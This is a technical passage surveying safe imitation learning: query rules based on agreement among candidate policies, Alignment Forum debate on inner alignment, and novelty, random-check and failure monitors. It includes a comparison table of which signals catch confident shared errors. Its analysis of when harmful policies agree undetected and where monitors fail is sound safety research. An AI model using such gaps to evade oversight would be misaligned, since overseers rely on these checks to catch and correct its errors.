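The learner takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and it queries with the remaining probability of 0.3.

If the true policy is in the top set, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the expert would be. An action that the expert never takes therefore has probability zero. Other actions can become slightly more common overall, because the expert also acts when queried. If policy 1 is the true one, B occurs with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the expert always acts.

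Under this rule, one disagreeing policy is enough to make a query likely, whereas a variance threshold averages its disagreement over all the policies. If 49 policies give A a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01, the learner queries with probability 0.98.

### The guarantees and their size

Cohen and colleagues prove five main results:

- The probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most α divided by its prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is 1 per cent over the learner's whole lifetime.
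- The query probability shrinks towards zero. The learner may go on querying forever, but less and less often.
- While the true policy stays in the top set, the learner's action probabilities approach the expert's.
- Under the same condition, the difference between the courses of events that the learner and the expert would produce grows more slowly than the number of steps.
- An event that would be extremely unlikely if the expert acted the whole time is also unlikely with the learner, again while the true policy stays in the top set.

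The last two results also require that the environment and the expert's behaviour do not depend on who chose the earlier actions.

The first result is strong, but the bounds on queries and unlikely events are very loose. If θ is the query probability at each step and there are |A| possible actions, the second result states that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where w is the true policy's prior weight. For two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The bound on unlikely events contains the same quantity. Over 1,000 steps, it only falls below 1 for events that the expert would cause with a probability of less than about 1 in 10 to the power of 7 million. It therefore shows that the risk falls as the expert's own risk falls, but gives no usable figure for a real robot.

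In a simulation, the algorithm performed far better than the bounds guarantee. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing four features each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, the agent chooses each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies, one of which is the agent's. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one.

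With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner averaged 486.75 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps across 20 runs, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner queried on roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. If all the policies start with equal weight, the formula above gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this problem.

One decision in the simulation shows how cautious the rule is. After 1,000 steps, the policy with the most weight gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.222. Other policies in the top set gave it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, so the learner chose it on its own with probability only 0.111.

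The simulation satisfies realizability by design. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is an infeasible assumption in many real settings, because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. The designer must also guess the true policy's prior weight to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for making that guess.

### When the true policy is missing

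Suppose the top set contains two policies, which give A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97 in a certain state, while the expert always chooses B there. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that either policy gives it, so it takes A 95 per cent of the time and B 3 per cent, and queries the expert the remaining 2 per cent. It rarely queries because both policies give the wrong action a similarly high probability.

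The labels from those occasional queries can repair the error if a better policy is among the candidates but has too little weight to be in the top set. Suppose one candidate gives B a probability of 0.99 but starts with a billionth of the weight of each retained policy. Each label "B" multiplies its weight by about 20 relative to the better of the two retained policies, since 0.99/0.05 = 19.8. With α = 0.001, the candidate enters the top set after five labels. The learner then queries 96 per cent of the time in this state, and after ten labels the candidate is the only policy left. But at a query rate of 2 per cent, the first five labels take about 250 visits on average, and the learner acts wrongly on nearly 240 of them.

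If no candidate chooses B reliably, the same labels make the problem worse. Each label favours the policy that gives B a probability of 0.05 over the one that gives it 0.03. After 14 labels, or about 700 visits, the 0.03 policy drops out of the top set. Only one policy then remains, so there is no disagreement and the query probability falls to zero, though the learner still chooses A 95 per cent of the time. Data collection in this state then stalls unless labels from other states bring back a second policy.

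If the policies in the top set always choose A, data collection stalls immediately. The lowest probability they assign to A is 1, so the learner never queries in this state, and a better candidate outside the top set gains no weight from it. The same happens in the steering example, where all five networks assign probability 1 to turning right.

### How many queries does unanimity cost?

Michael Cohen presented the algorithm on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Much of the discussion was about *query complexity*, which here means how the number of queries depends on the weights of the candidate policies.

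Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who replied, described a difficult case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted policies, only one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions at which a wrong action could be disastrous. At each of 999 decisions, a different wrong policy disagrees with all the other policies. At the remaining decision, all the wrong policies choose the same disastrous action, and only the correct policy differs. The learner doesn't know in advance which decision this is.

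The learner cannot tell which decision is critical, because at every decision one policy disagrees with all the others. It therefore has to keep querying until the critical decision has passed or only the true policy is left, which could take 999 queries. A majority vote would be right at the other 999 decisions but choose the disastrous action at the critical one. An ensemble of five policies drawn at random from the list would have a 0.5 per cent chance of including the true one, so at the critical decision its members would almost certainly agree on the wrong action and the learner would not query.

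In this case, the number of queries grows in inverse proportion to the true policy's prior weight. If each answer instead ruled out half of the policies, ten queries would be enough. The difference is enormous for realistic models of a person, where Christiano expected the true policy's prior weight to be less than 1 in 2^(10¹⁴).

Cohen agreed that unanimity can require this many queries and that the proven bound is even worse, but considered the case implausible, at least early in learning, because many wrong policies would fail on the same ordinary observations. If each label removes about half of the competing weight, the true policy's weight roughly doubles each time, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1 over its prior weight. Christiano replied that this step needs its own analysis and would be worth formalising if the aim is a theorem. Cohen agreed, but thought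 a formal version might only restate the verbal argument in mathematical notation and call it an assumption.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that does not require unanimity. It applies to two possible actions, 0 and 1, and to policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The designer has to know two numbers: δ, a lower limit on the true policy's prior weight, and ε, an upper limit on the total weight of all the dangerous policies. The learner first discards every policy with a weight below δ. At each decision, p₀ and p₁ are the total prior weights of the policies that predict 0 and 1, counting only those that no label has contradicted:

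- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, choose 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, choose 1.
- Otherwise, query the expert.

Removing all the dangerous policies would change the difference between p₀ and p₁ by at most ε, so it could not reverse a vote won by more than ε. The rule is safe if a vote among the remaining policies is safe. Kosoy assumed that such a vote is safe but did not prove it.

The number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. At first, the learner queries only when the vote is close, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, when the remaining weight is close to ε, each answer removes at least one policy of weight δ or more, and at most about ε/δ of those are left. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, both terms are about 10. With the same δ, requiring unanimity could take almost 10,000 queries.

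Kosoy's rule needs fewer queries because it assumes that dangerous policies have little weight. In Christiano's case they have almost all the weight, so ε is close to 1, no vote is won by a large enough margin, and the rule again requires unanimity. Christiano accepted that the rule settles the query complexity for experts who do not act at random, and expected about (ε/δ)² queries for those who do. Whether ε/δ is small enough in practice remained open, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

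### Keeping too few policies

In comments on the post, Koen Holtman discusses the choice of α. Suppose nothing yet distinguishes 10¹⁰ policies, so they have equal weight, and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds only 10⁴ of them, because the next policy would have less than a ten-thousandth of the combined weight. The true policy has a one in a million chance of being included, and if the included policies all choose the same disastrous action, the learner takes it without querying. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set contains every policy and the learner queries.

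This does not contradict the theorem. The true policy's prior weight is 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound on the probability of losing that policy is α divided by 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁶, which guarantees nothing. Cohen replied that wrong policies lose their weight once they are wrong. But they lose it only when the learner queries the expert, and Holtman pointed out that the disaster might already have removed the expert.

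Vlad Mikulik pointed out that an engineer can't list and weigh every possible neural network, so a practical version would use a sample of trained networks, whose errors might be correlated. Cohen agreed that they might be, and claimed to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. The theorem therefore does not cover an ensemble of trained networks, even if the learner uses the same lowest-probability rule.

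*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) discusses the general method as a *consensus algorithm*, which keeps a finite set of hypotheses, outputs a prediction only if they agree, and otherwise asks for feedback. If at least one of 100 hypotheses is harmless and always at least as accurate as the others, the harmful ones can only agree with the harmless one or cause a query. Demski objects that this requires more than ordinary realizability, because the true hypothesis must be among the candidates and also stay among the 100 best at all times.

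In an exchange with Cohen, Demski gave the example of learning to imitate a woman named Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. No realistic hypothesis gets all of them right from the start. A harmless hypothesis might be right about flowers, while a harmful one might be right about butter. If butter becomes important to Sally for a while, the harmless hypothesis makes more errors and may fall out of the top 100 hypotheses. Those that remain can then agree on a harmful action.

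Cohen's theorem rules this out when one hypothesis is exactly right (realizability), because that hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall far behind. When every hypothesis is partly wrong, their ranking can keep changing, and no fixed number of retained hypotheses is certain to be enough. Cohen answered that over a finite period one harmless hypothesis will finish ahead of the other harmless ones, and that its weight can't have been extremely low earlier, or it would not have recovered. A capable learner could also create a new hypothesis that is right about both flowers and butter. Both points are reasonable, but neither replaces the proof that realizability allows.

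### Using similarity instead of weights

A learner can also decide when to query by comparing the current state with labelled ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose mistakes may be irreparable and whose only feedback is the expert's answers. They assume that the expert's action in a similar state is nearly as safe as the right action in the current one. Specifically, copying the expert's action from a labelled state x′ to the current state x reduces the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, where L is a fixed number.

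*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a query rule in which the learner acts if the state is close to relevant earlier queries and otherwise asks for help. At an unfamiliar bend, such a learner would ask for help even if every predictor predicted a right turn.

The similarity assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the expert could always avoid one. Their guarantee also requires the expert's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting with no risk of catastrophe. With both assumptions, the learner's total excess risk over the expert and its query rate approach zero as the number of steps grows.

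This approach uses a measure of distance instead of prior weights, but it still requires a form of realizability, because the policy class must contain the expert's policy. The distance measure must also separate states that need different actions. If it places an unfamiliar left-hand bend close to a familiar right-hand one, the learner will treat the new bend as familiar and turn the wrong way.

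### Choosing policies that disagree in the new setting

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, present an algorithm called SeqRejectron, which uses a small number of policies from the version space instead of all of them. It is meant for a learner that trains in one environment and then acts in another where the same actions may have different effects, such as a car trained on dry roads and used on ice. The learner has two kinds of data:

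- runs by the expert in the training environment, with the expert's actions as labels;
- runs by the same expert in the new environment that show only the states, like dashcam footage without the steering commands.

The basic version of SeqRejectron uses deterministic policies. It first finds all the policies in a given class that match every labelled action, and picks any one of them as the *base policy*. It then chooses some of the others as *validators*. The learner follows the base policy until the first state where any validator would act differently, and stops there.

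Using every policy in the version space as a validator would be safe but could make the learner stop almost everywhere, including on familiar roads. A few validators chosen at random could easily miss an important disagreement, such as when only a small share of the policies in the version space would turn left at the bend.

SeqRejectron uses the unlabelled runs to identify which disagreements matter. For any policy in the version space, it can find the first state in each run where that policy and the base policy differ. The expert's policy is in the version space but unknown, so the validators have to work whichever candidate it is. Goel and colleagues therefore look for a way to draw validator sets at random so that, on average, the validators stop later than any given candidate alone would in at most a fraction ρ of the runs.

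Sets of about 1/ρ validators are enough, regardless of the number of policies or the length of the runs. Suppose an opponent draws a candidate at random from a known distribution, and SeqRejectron draws K validators from the same distribution. In each run, all K + 1 policies have an equal chance of being the first to differ from the base policy, so the probability that the opponent's candidate is strictly first is at most 1/(K + 1). With 20 validators, this bound is just under 5 per cent.

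In practice, SeqRejectron isn't given the opponent's distribution. But by the *minimax theorem* of game theory, if there are validators that work well against each distribution the opponent might use, then there is one way of drawing validators that works well against all of them. Goel and colleagues find it by simulating the game over many rounds. The opponent keeps shifting towards candidates that the validators miss, and the simulation draws new validators from the opponent's latest distribution.

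Suppose half of the unlabelled runs pass the bend, the expert turns left there, and the expert and the base policy differ nowhere else. With ρ = 0.05, at most one in ten validator sets can then lack a policy that turns left. SeqRejectron combines several sets, so it is very unlikely to miss the bend. But if only 4 per cent of the runs pass the bend, the condition holds even when no validator turns left. The guarantee limits the average cost over all runs, so the learner may still fail to stop in a rare state.

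The runs must come from the expert so that they include the states where the learner would make its first mistake. Until the base policy differs from the expert's policy, both produce the same kinds of run, so checking the validators on the expert's runs covers the learner's path up to that point. Without recordings from the new environment, SeqRejectron could not determine which of the many possible disagreements the learner would meet there.

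### How much data the guarantee needs

SeqRejectron's guarantee limits how often the learner stops in the training environment and how much more cost it incurs than the expert in the new environment before stopping. With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled runs, both limits roughly halve when the number of runs quadruples. Run length affects the limits only through the largest possible cost of a run and the size of the policy class. Treating every step as a separate decision would multiply the data needed by the square of the run length.

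The guarantee still requires a lot of data. For a class of a million policies, a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails and ρ = 0.05, SeqRejectron uses up to 140 validators. Limiting the stopping rate to 5 per cent then takes about 78,000 labelled runs. With the same number of unlabelled runs, the bound on the extra cost is about a quarter of the maximum cost of a run.

For policies that act partly at random, a single disagreement means little, so SeqRejectron adds up small differences over the run. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of action probabilities,

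d² = 1 − Σₐ √(p(a)·q(a)),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If the base policy chooses left with probability 0.5 and a validator with probability 0.6, the difference at that step is only about 0.005. After 99 such steps, the total exceeds 0.5, and a learner with that threshold stops. The data requirement grows faster in this case. To reach an error limit of e, the proven bound needs labelled runs in proportion to 1/e⁵ in the worst case. Goel and colleagues also prove that no method of this general kind can do better than 1/e³.

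They tested this version in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The new environment added wind, which was absent in training, and a stronger random push at the start. Each of 20 trials used 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled runs. With a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed control to the expert in the training environment but reliably did so in the new one. Adding validators made it hand over more often, especially in the new environment, but the effect soon levelled off.

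Encouragingly, three validators were enough in the main test. Goel and colleagues chose them by sampling policies that roughly fitted the labels and picking those that differed most from the base policy on the unlabelled runs, not by using the game. The test therefore supports choosing validators for their disagreement in the new environment, but it does not test the algorithm with the proven guarantee.

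### When no policy matches the expert

SeqRejectron also has a version for *misspecification*, where the expert's policy is not in the class. The class may then contain no policy that matches every label, so the algorithm starts from the policy that disagrees with the expert in the fewest labelled runs. Validators may also contradict some labels, with a penalty for doing so.

Its guarantee depends on Δ, which measures how closely the best policy in the class can imitate the expert. A policy's disagreement rate is the share of runs in which it would differ from the expert at least once, in whichever of the two environments that share is higher. Δ is the lowest disagreement rate in the class. With enough data, the limits on the stopping rate and extra cost grow roughly with the square root of Δ. For example, if Δ is 1 per cent, ten validators and a suitable penalty limit the stopping rate to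 21 per cent and the extra cost to 21 per cent of the largest possible cost.

Goel and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, and it improves on a guarantee that requires an exact match. But Δ counts whole runs, so small errors add up. A policy with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of differing from the expert at each step will differ at least once in 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs. And if every policy in the class turns right at the bend, and half of the expert's runs in the new environment pass that bend, Δ is at least 50 per cent and the guarantee is nearly vacuous. All the validators would agree with the base policy there, so the learner would not stop.

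SeqRejectron stops without querying the expert. It adds no labels to its data, so a car that stops at the bend will stop there again in the next run. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert finishes the run after the learner stops. Adding the expert's actions to the training data would turn each handover into a query, and the expert's left turn at the bend would remove every policy that turns right there from the version space. Their guarantees cover only a single round of training, not this repeated process.

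## What can expose an error on which all predictors agree?

If every policy the learner considers steers the car right at a bend where the expert would turn left, comparing the policies cannot reveal the error. Other signals can reveal it, such as a state unlike any labelled one, a label requested at random, a visible failure during the run, or a person stepping in. Each of these signals misses some shared errors, and several work only once the car is already leaving the road.

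### Distance from the labelled states

CRSAIL, which *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* introduced in 2025, ignores the predicted actions and looks only at where the labelled states lie:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings and let it run for several episodes without requesting labels.
2. For each state it visits, calculate the distance to the K-th nearest labelled state. The main tests used K = 5, so a single stray label does not make a whole region count as familiar.
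3. Set a threshold R that a share α of these distances exceed.
4. In each later episode, let the learner act until the end. The expert then labels every visited state whose distance exceeds R, and the policy retrains.

The third step comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the ranking of earlier scores. If later states came from the same distribution as the first policy's states, at most about a fraction α of them would trigger a query. In practice, the policy changes and successive states resemble each other, so α can be used to adjust the query rate but does not guarantee a limit on it.

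The tests used α = 0.93 or 0.95, so at first more than nine in ten of the states the policy visited would count as novel. The query rate falls later, as each label makes nearby states familiar. CRSAIL sets the threshold only once because recalculating it from the current policy's states would keep marking about the same share of them as novel, however much the learner had already covered.

In balancing a double pendulum, CRSAIL used 96 per cent fewer labels than DAgger and 65 per cent fewer than the earlier method that needed the fewest. When a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, the reductions were 72 and 48 per cent. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, CRSAIL needed 33 per cent more labels than ThriftyDAgger. The expert there usually falls after a few hops, so the labelled data already contain failures, and a state's novelty is a weaker sign of whether the learner needs help.

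On the pushing task, ThriftyDAgger reached the expert's level in all five runs when it started with 1,000 labelled states, but in only one of five when it started with 20,000. It made about 1,300 queries per run in both cases. CRSAIL succeeded in all 25 of its runs. ThriftyDAgger's failures are consistent with a local stall, in which more demonstrations make the predictors agree without making them right, although queries misplaced for some other reason would produce the same results.

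A fixed novelty threshold can also stop queries too early. With α = 0.6 and 1,000 initial states, only two of five CRSAIL runs reached the expert's level.

### Predicting a random network

In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) measure novelty without calculating distances. Their method, RND-DAgger, trains a network on the labelled states to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose random weights are never trained. The trained network's error is small in states like those and tends to be larger elsewhere. The random outputs are unrelated to steering, so the error can be large at the bend even if every predictor outputs 0.30 there.

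When the error exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over. In the experiments, the threshold was twice the average error on the training data. The expert hands control back only after the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps, which prevents a series of very short takeovers.

In a simulated maze, RND-DAgger's policy reached its goal in 72 per cent of tests, compared with 63 per cent for EnsembleDAgger and 58 per cent for LazyDAgger. In a racing game, all three succeeded in about 95 per cent of tests, but RND-DAgger needed 368 handovers and the others needed around 3,000 each. On HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger matched EnsembleDAgger's reward with half as many handovers, although LazyDAgger had fewer still. The experts in these tests were programs. In a separate racing test with a human driver, RND-DAgger did about as well as HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations,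 and the driver spent much less time watching the screen.

### What novelty misses

Neither method is likely to detect a shared error in a familiar state, such as when the car that repeats its previous action has stopped for no reason. The recordings contain thousands of frames of a stationary car, so this state is close to many labelled ones and its novelty is low.

The same can happen at the bend after the first few labels. Once five labelled states lie within distance R, CRSAIL stops querying there, whether or not the predictors have learned from those labels. If they still rely on the missing warning sign, the car turns right again and CRSAIL counts the state as covered. AIM's learned score suits this case better because it stays high in labelled states that the learner still gets wrong.

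Novelty also depends on how the designer represents a state. In CRSAIL's tests, each state consisted of 9 to 23 numbers, such as positions and speeds. A camera image has far more, and a change in the light can alter most of them without changing the right action. Measuring novelty in a trained network's features avoids some of these irrelevant differences but brings back the problem of the shared backbone. If two bends have the same features, the distance between them is zero, so the novelty rule misses the error that the predictors share.

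Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, observed a related problem with robot arms. Their learned novelty scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

Novelty can cause needless queries too. Biré and colleagues give the example of observations that keep changing at random, which always look new. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, reduce false alarms with FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if both recent observations are novel and the policy's sampled actions are widely scattered. It predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods across five test environments.

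Requiring both warnings is the wrong choice for a shared error, however. At the bend the observations are novel but the predicted actions agree, so FIPER would not raise an alarm. ThriftyDAgger requires only one of the two warnings, which leads to more queries but means that a novelty warning still counts when the predictors agree.

### Random checks

A learner can also request some labels regardless of any signal. If every visit to a state has at least a probability p of producing a label, the chance of getting none in n visits is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Data collection therefore cannot stall permanently in a region to which the learner keeps returning, however strongly the predictors agree and however the designer represents the state. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) likewise notes that random selection keeps a learner from systematically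 excluding any part of the sample space.

Suppose the learner checks 2 per cent of its steps at random and spends 30 steps of each episode at the bend. The chance of at least one label there is

- 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, in one episode;
- 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8 per cent, in ten episodes.

On average, the first label arrives in the second or third episode, and an episode of 1,000 steps requires 20 labels. Rare states take much longer to be labelled. If the learner spends only one step in the bad region every ten episodes, it needs about 1,500 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one label there.

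One label may not be enough to correct the policy. Suppose the predictors cannot distinguish the bend from 49 labelled right-hand bends where the expert steered at 0.30. Adding one label of −0.40 moves the best-fitting action from 0.30 to 0.286, so the car still turns right. A flexible network that can distinguish the bends might fit the new label exactly, but change its steering only in states very close to the labelled one.

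The label can still restart data collection. When each predictor trains on its own bootstrap sample, the new example will probably be in some of the samples but not all. If only the predictors trained on it change their action, the variance rises and the ordinary disagreement rule starts to query at the bend, so the random check only has to supply the first label.

### Weighting the checks

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turn random checks into a guarantee. Their learner queries state x_t with a probability p_t that it may choose from everything it has seen so far. If it receives the label, it counts that example 1/p_t times in training. The estimated error of a policy h after T states is

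L_T(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Q_t / p_t) · ℓ(h(x_t), y_t),

where Q_t is 1 if the learner queried and 0 otherwise, y_t is the label and ℓ is the error on that example. A state with a 2 per cent chance of a query contributes 50 times its error on 2 per cent of occasions, which gives the right amount on average. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states the condition for this plainly: every query probability must be above zero. Where it is zero, no weight can make up for the missing labels.

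If p_t never falls below some p_min, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate for every policy in a finite class H is within

(√2 / p_min) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true error. The learner therefore eventually finds the best policy in the class. Unlike the guarantees for learners that act only when all plausible policies agree, this one doesn't require the expert's policy to be in the class.

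The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a million policies, p_min = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, estimating every error to within 0.05 takes about 1.4 million states. Lowering p_min to 0.02 multiplies that by 25. The theorem also assumes that the states come from one fixed distribution, but the states an imitation learner visits change with its policy. Li and Zhang's guarantee for MFTPL-P also relies on labels for randomly chosen states and allows the policy to change, but it requires further assumptions.

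Giving the single label at the bend more weight helps, but only partly. If −0.40 counts 50 times against the 49 labels of 0.30, the best-fitting action becomes −0.05. That is closer to the expert's action, but the car would also steer wrongly at the right-hand bends. A mistaken label from a tired expert would also count 50 times.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a version that closely resembles a disagreement rule with a safety floor. They trained ten decision trees on bootstrap samples of the first tenth of the data and set the query probability to

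p_min + (1 − p_min) × (the largest difference in error between any two trees),

with p_min = 0.1. When all the trees agree, the learner still queries one time in ten. On images of handwritten digits, this matched the accuracy of full labelling with 66 per cent of the labels. On five other data sets it used between 40 and 82 per cent of the labels, and its error rate was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than with all of them. The floor therefore did not cancel the savings from selective querying, although these were classification tasks with fixed data.

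### Checking more often after mistakes

A constant check rate is wasteful if the learner is nearly always right when it chooses not to ask. Brantley and colleagues adjust the rate in LEAQI, their method for labelling words. When its classifier predicts that the expert would agree with the cheap source, such as a dictionary, LEAQI still queries the expert with probability

√((m + 1) / t),

where t is the number of past queries of this kind and m is the number in which the classifier was wrong. After 100 queries with three mistakes, the probability is 20 per cent. After 400 queries, still with three mistakes, it is 10 per cent. New mistakes push it up again. This is the apple-tasting remedy for one-sided feedback.

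LEAQI keeps separate counts for each label the heuristic suggests, so that a long record of correct predictions about ordinary words doesn't reduce the checks on names. It also makes extra queries for very common labels, because the rare disagreements there matter most for finding names.

As published, LEAQI would do little about a confident shared error. It considers a query only with probability b/(b + z), where z is the gap between the policy's scores for its best and second-best labels and b is a constant set to 0.5. With a gap of 4.5, that probability is 10 per cent, and it falls further as the policy becomes more confident. The apple-tasting checks apply only to cases that pass this first test.

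A robot could instead apply the formula directly to states where its predictors agree. It would need separate counts for different kinds of state, as LEAQI has for different labels. With a single count, 1,000 correct checks on straight roads would lower the rate of checks at the bend to about 3 per cent.

### Learning from the expert's corrections

Once labels arrive, they can also show that the learner's confidence is misplaced. ConformalDAgger, from Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, puts an interval around each predicted action and queries the expert when the interval is too wide. Whenever an expert action arrives, the method updates the interval's half-width q:

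q ← q + (γ/p)·(err − α).

Here err is 1 if the expert's action is outside the interval and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of receiving a label at that step, γ sets the step size, and α is the target share of misses. With α = 0.1, one miss widens the interval as much as nine hits narrow it. If the learner predicts 0.30 at the bend and the expert steers at −0.40, the interval widens no matter how closely the predictors agree.

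In the main simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and after several episodes the expert switched to a different goal. At the switch, the expert's actions all fell outside a band of three standard deviations around the predictions of a three-member EnsembleDAgger. The predictors clearly agreed on the wrong action in familiar states, although the cause was a change in the expert rather than a gap in the data. ConformalDAgger raised the share of steps with expert feedback from about 20 to 60 per cent, while EnsembleDAgger stayed near 30 per cent. When the robot's starting position changed instead, ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage.

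A narrow interval at the bend stays narrow unless a label arrives. The simulated expert gave feedback with a probability of 20 per cent at every step, even without a request, which is equivalent to random checks at ten times the rate in the example above. Over 30 steps at the bend, this gives a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one label.

The width also applies to the whole run and resets for the next one. A correction at the bend makes the learner more cautious for the rest of that run, but the method does not record that the bend was the problem. The learner can pick that up only by retraining on the new labels.

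### Watching the policy's features

TimelyDAgger, which Zhao and colleagues developed for large pretrained robot policies, monitors the features that pass from the vision-language model to the part that produces movements. It finds the main directions in which these features vary across successful demonstrations, measures how much of the current feature vector those directions cannot reproduce, and triggers a takeover when that remainder is large. This is another measure of novelty, so it also misses unfamiliar scenes that produce familiar features.

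After each takeover, TimelyDAgger adjusts its threshold. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so TimelyDAgger lowers the threshold. If the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the request came too early, so TimelyDAgger raises it. The threshold applies to every state in the task, so a few premature requests at a junction could also make a request at the bend less likely.

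The experiments show how much the timing of a takeover matters. On a task of opening a drawer and moving an object, Zhao and colleagues collected the same number of expert actions with takeovers at different fixed times. Retraining gave a success rate of 42 per cent when the expert took over immediately and 78 per cent when the expert took over at step 80. In 12 of 15 comparisons, takeovers after a visible failure led to lower success than the same number of expert actions from complete demonstrations. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15.

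### Detecting that something has gone wrong

A monitor that checks the outcome doesn't depend on the policy's confidence. In Reward-DAgger, Li and colleagues use a separate vision model that estimates task progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot requests help if estimated progress drops sharply over a short period (for example, when the robot loses its grip on an object) or fails to rise over a longer one. At its best setting on each of four simulated tasks, this rule had a *balanced accuracy* of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing scores 0.5.

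The rule is designed to trigger only after a drop or a delay. It would detect a dropped block in time to teach the robot how to pick it up again, but it would trigger too late to keep a car on the road.

FAIL-Detect, a system built by Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when the current run stops resembling them. Its best scores averaged about 76 per cent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. The alarms often came at the moment a part slipped from the gripper or a hammer fell. When the researchers changed the setting on real robots, alarm thresholds from the original setting sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones.

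*ActProbe* (2026) compares a policy's successive plans and measures the size of its planned movements to warn of a failure before it is visible. This works well for a robot that hesitates or keeps changing its plans, but it may miss a car that smoothly follows a consistent plan to make a wrong turn.

Even a crude rule can catch errors that disagreement and novelty miss. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses a timer as a baseline for robots exploring tunnels. The timer calls the operator when a robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds. It would detect the car that has stopped for no reason, but it would also go off at every long red light. The paper's own method uses past missions to learn when a person's help leads to progress, which reduced unnecessary alerts. Records of those missions cover only occasions when someone helped,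 so they contain little information about a kind of failure that nobody noticed.

A person who watches and may interrupt, as in HG-DAgger, can use all of these signs and may also foresee trouble. This is the only signal here that can stop a confident error in a familiar state before it does harm, unless a check happens to come at the right moment. But it requires constant attention, and a person who reacts late detects the error only from its outcome, like any other outcome monitor.

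The table compares how each signal would deal with a confident error that all the predictors share.

| Signal | In an unfamiliar state | In a familiar state | Before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to labelled states (CRSAIL) | Yes, if the representation separates it from labelled states | No | No, labels come after the run |
| Error in predicting a random network (RND-DAgger) | Usually, with the same condition | No | Yes, if the expert can take over at once |
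| Novelty and scattered actions together (FIPER) | No | No | No |
| Random checks | Eventually | Eventually | Only by luck |
| Apple tasting, applied where predictors agree | Eventually, sooner after mistakes | Eventually, sooner after mistakes | Only by luck |
| Expert corrections (ConformalDAgger) | Once a label arrives | Once a label arrives | Only for later errors in the run |
| Unusual internal features (TimelyDAgger) | If the features change | Rarely | Sometimes |
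| Task progress (Reward-DAgger) | If progress drops or stalls | If progress drops or stalls | No, the error has already begun |
| A watching person | If the person notices | If the person notices | If the person foresees it |
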